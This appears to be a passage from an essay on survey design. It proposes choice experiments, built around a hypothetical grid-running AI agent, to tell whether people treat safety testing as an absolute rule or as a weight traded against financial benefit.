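A person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will contradict themselves about 24% of the time when asked the same question on two occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Whether to put safety first or judge each case is at least as controversial as these kidney choices, so some of Balic's 75 respondents who chose one of the two would probably have chosen the other a week later. The totals might have hardly changed, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Boerstler and colleagues examined only individual answers. But because people can change their answers, it is risky to describe any one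 respondent as a "safety first" person from a single answer.

Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature of the patients. Participants changed their answers more often when these weights gave the two patients similar scores, and they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. People seem to waver when a decision is close. Someone who follows a strict rule should therefore waver much less when the benefits grow, because no benefit makes the decision close for them.

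### A question that separates a rule from a weight

A choice experiment would work better than question 9. Respondents choose between specific options, and the researcher changes one feature at a time to see which changes affect their choice. For AI agents, the features should include the chance of harm, the benefit, the length of delay, and whether anyone could repair the harm. One question might read as follows.

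*A company has built an AI agent to run a country's electricity network. What should it do?*

| | Release now | Test for a year, then release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent ever causes a fatal blackout | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths in such a blackout | About 100 | About 100 |
| Savings for customers | $50 million a year, starting now | $50 million a year, starting in a year |

Waiting costs customers $50 million and prevents 0.09 deaths on average. A respondent who values preventing a death at $10 million would value the extra safety at $900,000 and release the agent now. One who weights harm a hundred times as heavily would value it at $90 million and wait.

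Someone who accepts no trade at all would give the same answer, so one question isn't enough to tell them apart. A second version could raise the savings to $5 billion a year, and a third could keep them at $50 million but make both risks ten times smaller. The table shows how four kinds of respondent would answer, assuming the one with a risk limit otherwise gives harm its ordinary weight.

| Respondent | Original question | Savings of $5 billion | Risks ten times smaller |
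|---|---|---|---|
| Gives harm its ordinary weight | Release | Release | Release |
| Gives harm 100 times that weight | Wait | Release | Release |
| Refuses any risk above 1 in 2,000 | Wait | Wait | Release |
| Gives safety lexical priority | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The larger benefit distinguishes a heavy weight on safety from a fixed priority, and the smaller risk distinguishes a limit on acceptable risk from lexical priority. The second version can show only that a respondent gives harm more than about 5,500 times its ordinary weight, not that the priority is absolute, because a person who gives harm 10,000 times its ordinary weight would also wait. That is enough for most practical purposes, since few companies will ever meet a larger benefit for so small a risk.

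Other versions would test the remaining distinctions. If the blackout killed nobody and engineers could restore power within a day, a person whose strict rule covers only irreversible harm would start to weigh the savings. If the agent prevented deaths instead of saving money, a respondent who had refused every financial benefit might release it early, because their priority is human life over money rather than safety testing over speed. A longer delay would show whether people who would wait one year would also wait ten.

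Because people's answers can be unstable, respondents should answer some of the questions again a week or two later, with the options in a different order. The researcher must also allow for slips. If people departed from their usual answer 14% of the time, a person with a perfectly strict rule would still appear to break it at least once in six questions about 60% of the time, so dropping everyone who slips once would remove many of the people the experiment is looking for. At a 1% rate, closer to what Boerstler and colleagues found for easy choices, such a person would appear to break the rule about 6% of the time.

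Random combinations of risks and benefits wouldn't work well either. Boerstler and colleagues tested their method on a simulated person who applied five rules in strict order and never made a mistake. They fitted a statistical model to the simulated answers from each session, and on average two of these models agreed on only about 89% of all possible choices. Sixty mostly random questions were too few to reveal a perfectly consistent rule, so the experiment needs some questions with extreme values.

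Making people choose also prevents them from calling everything important. In *AI Where It Matters*, Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft developers to pick exactly five of eight principles, such as reliability, privacy and fairness, that mattered most in AI tools for their own work. They emailed 8,000 developers and had 860 usable replies after removing incomplete, careless and ineligible ones. A survey of people who build AI agents would probably need about as many invitations, sent to a known list so that readers can see how many declined.

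The choice experiment would still record what people say they would do. Choosing a year of testing in an experiment doesn't lose anyone a bonus, so the developers at IBM who put safeguards off might well choose it. Researchers could ask the same teams for records of their last few releases and compare their choices with how long they actually waited, and for what reduction in risk.
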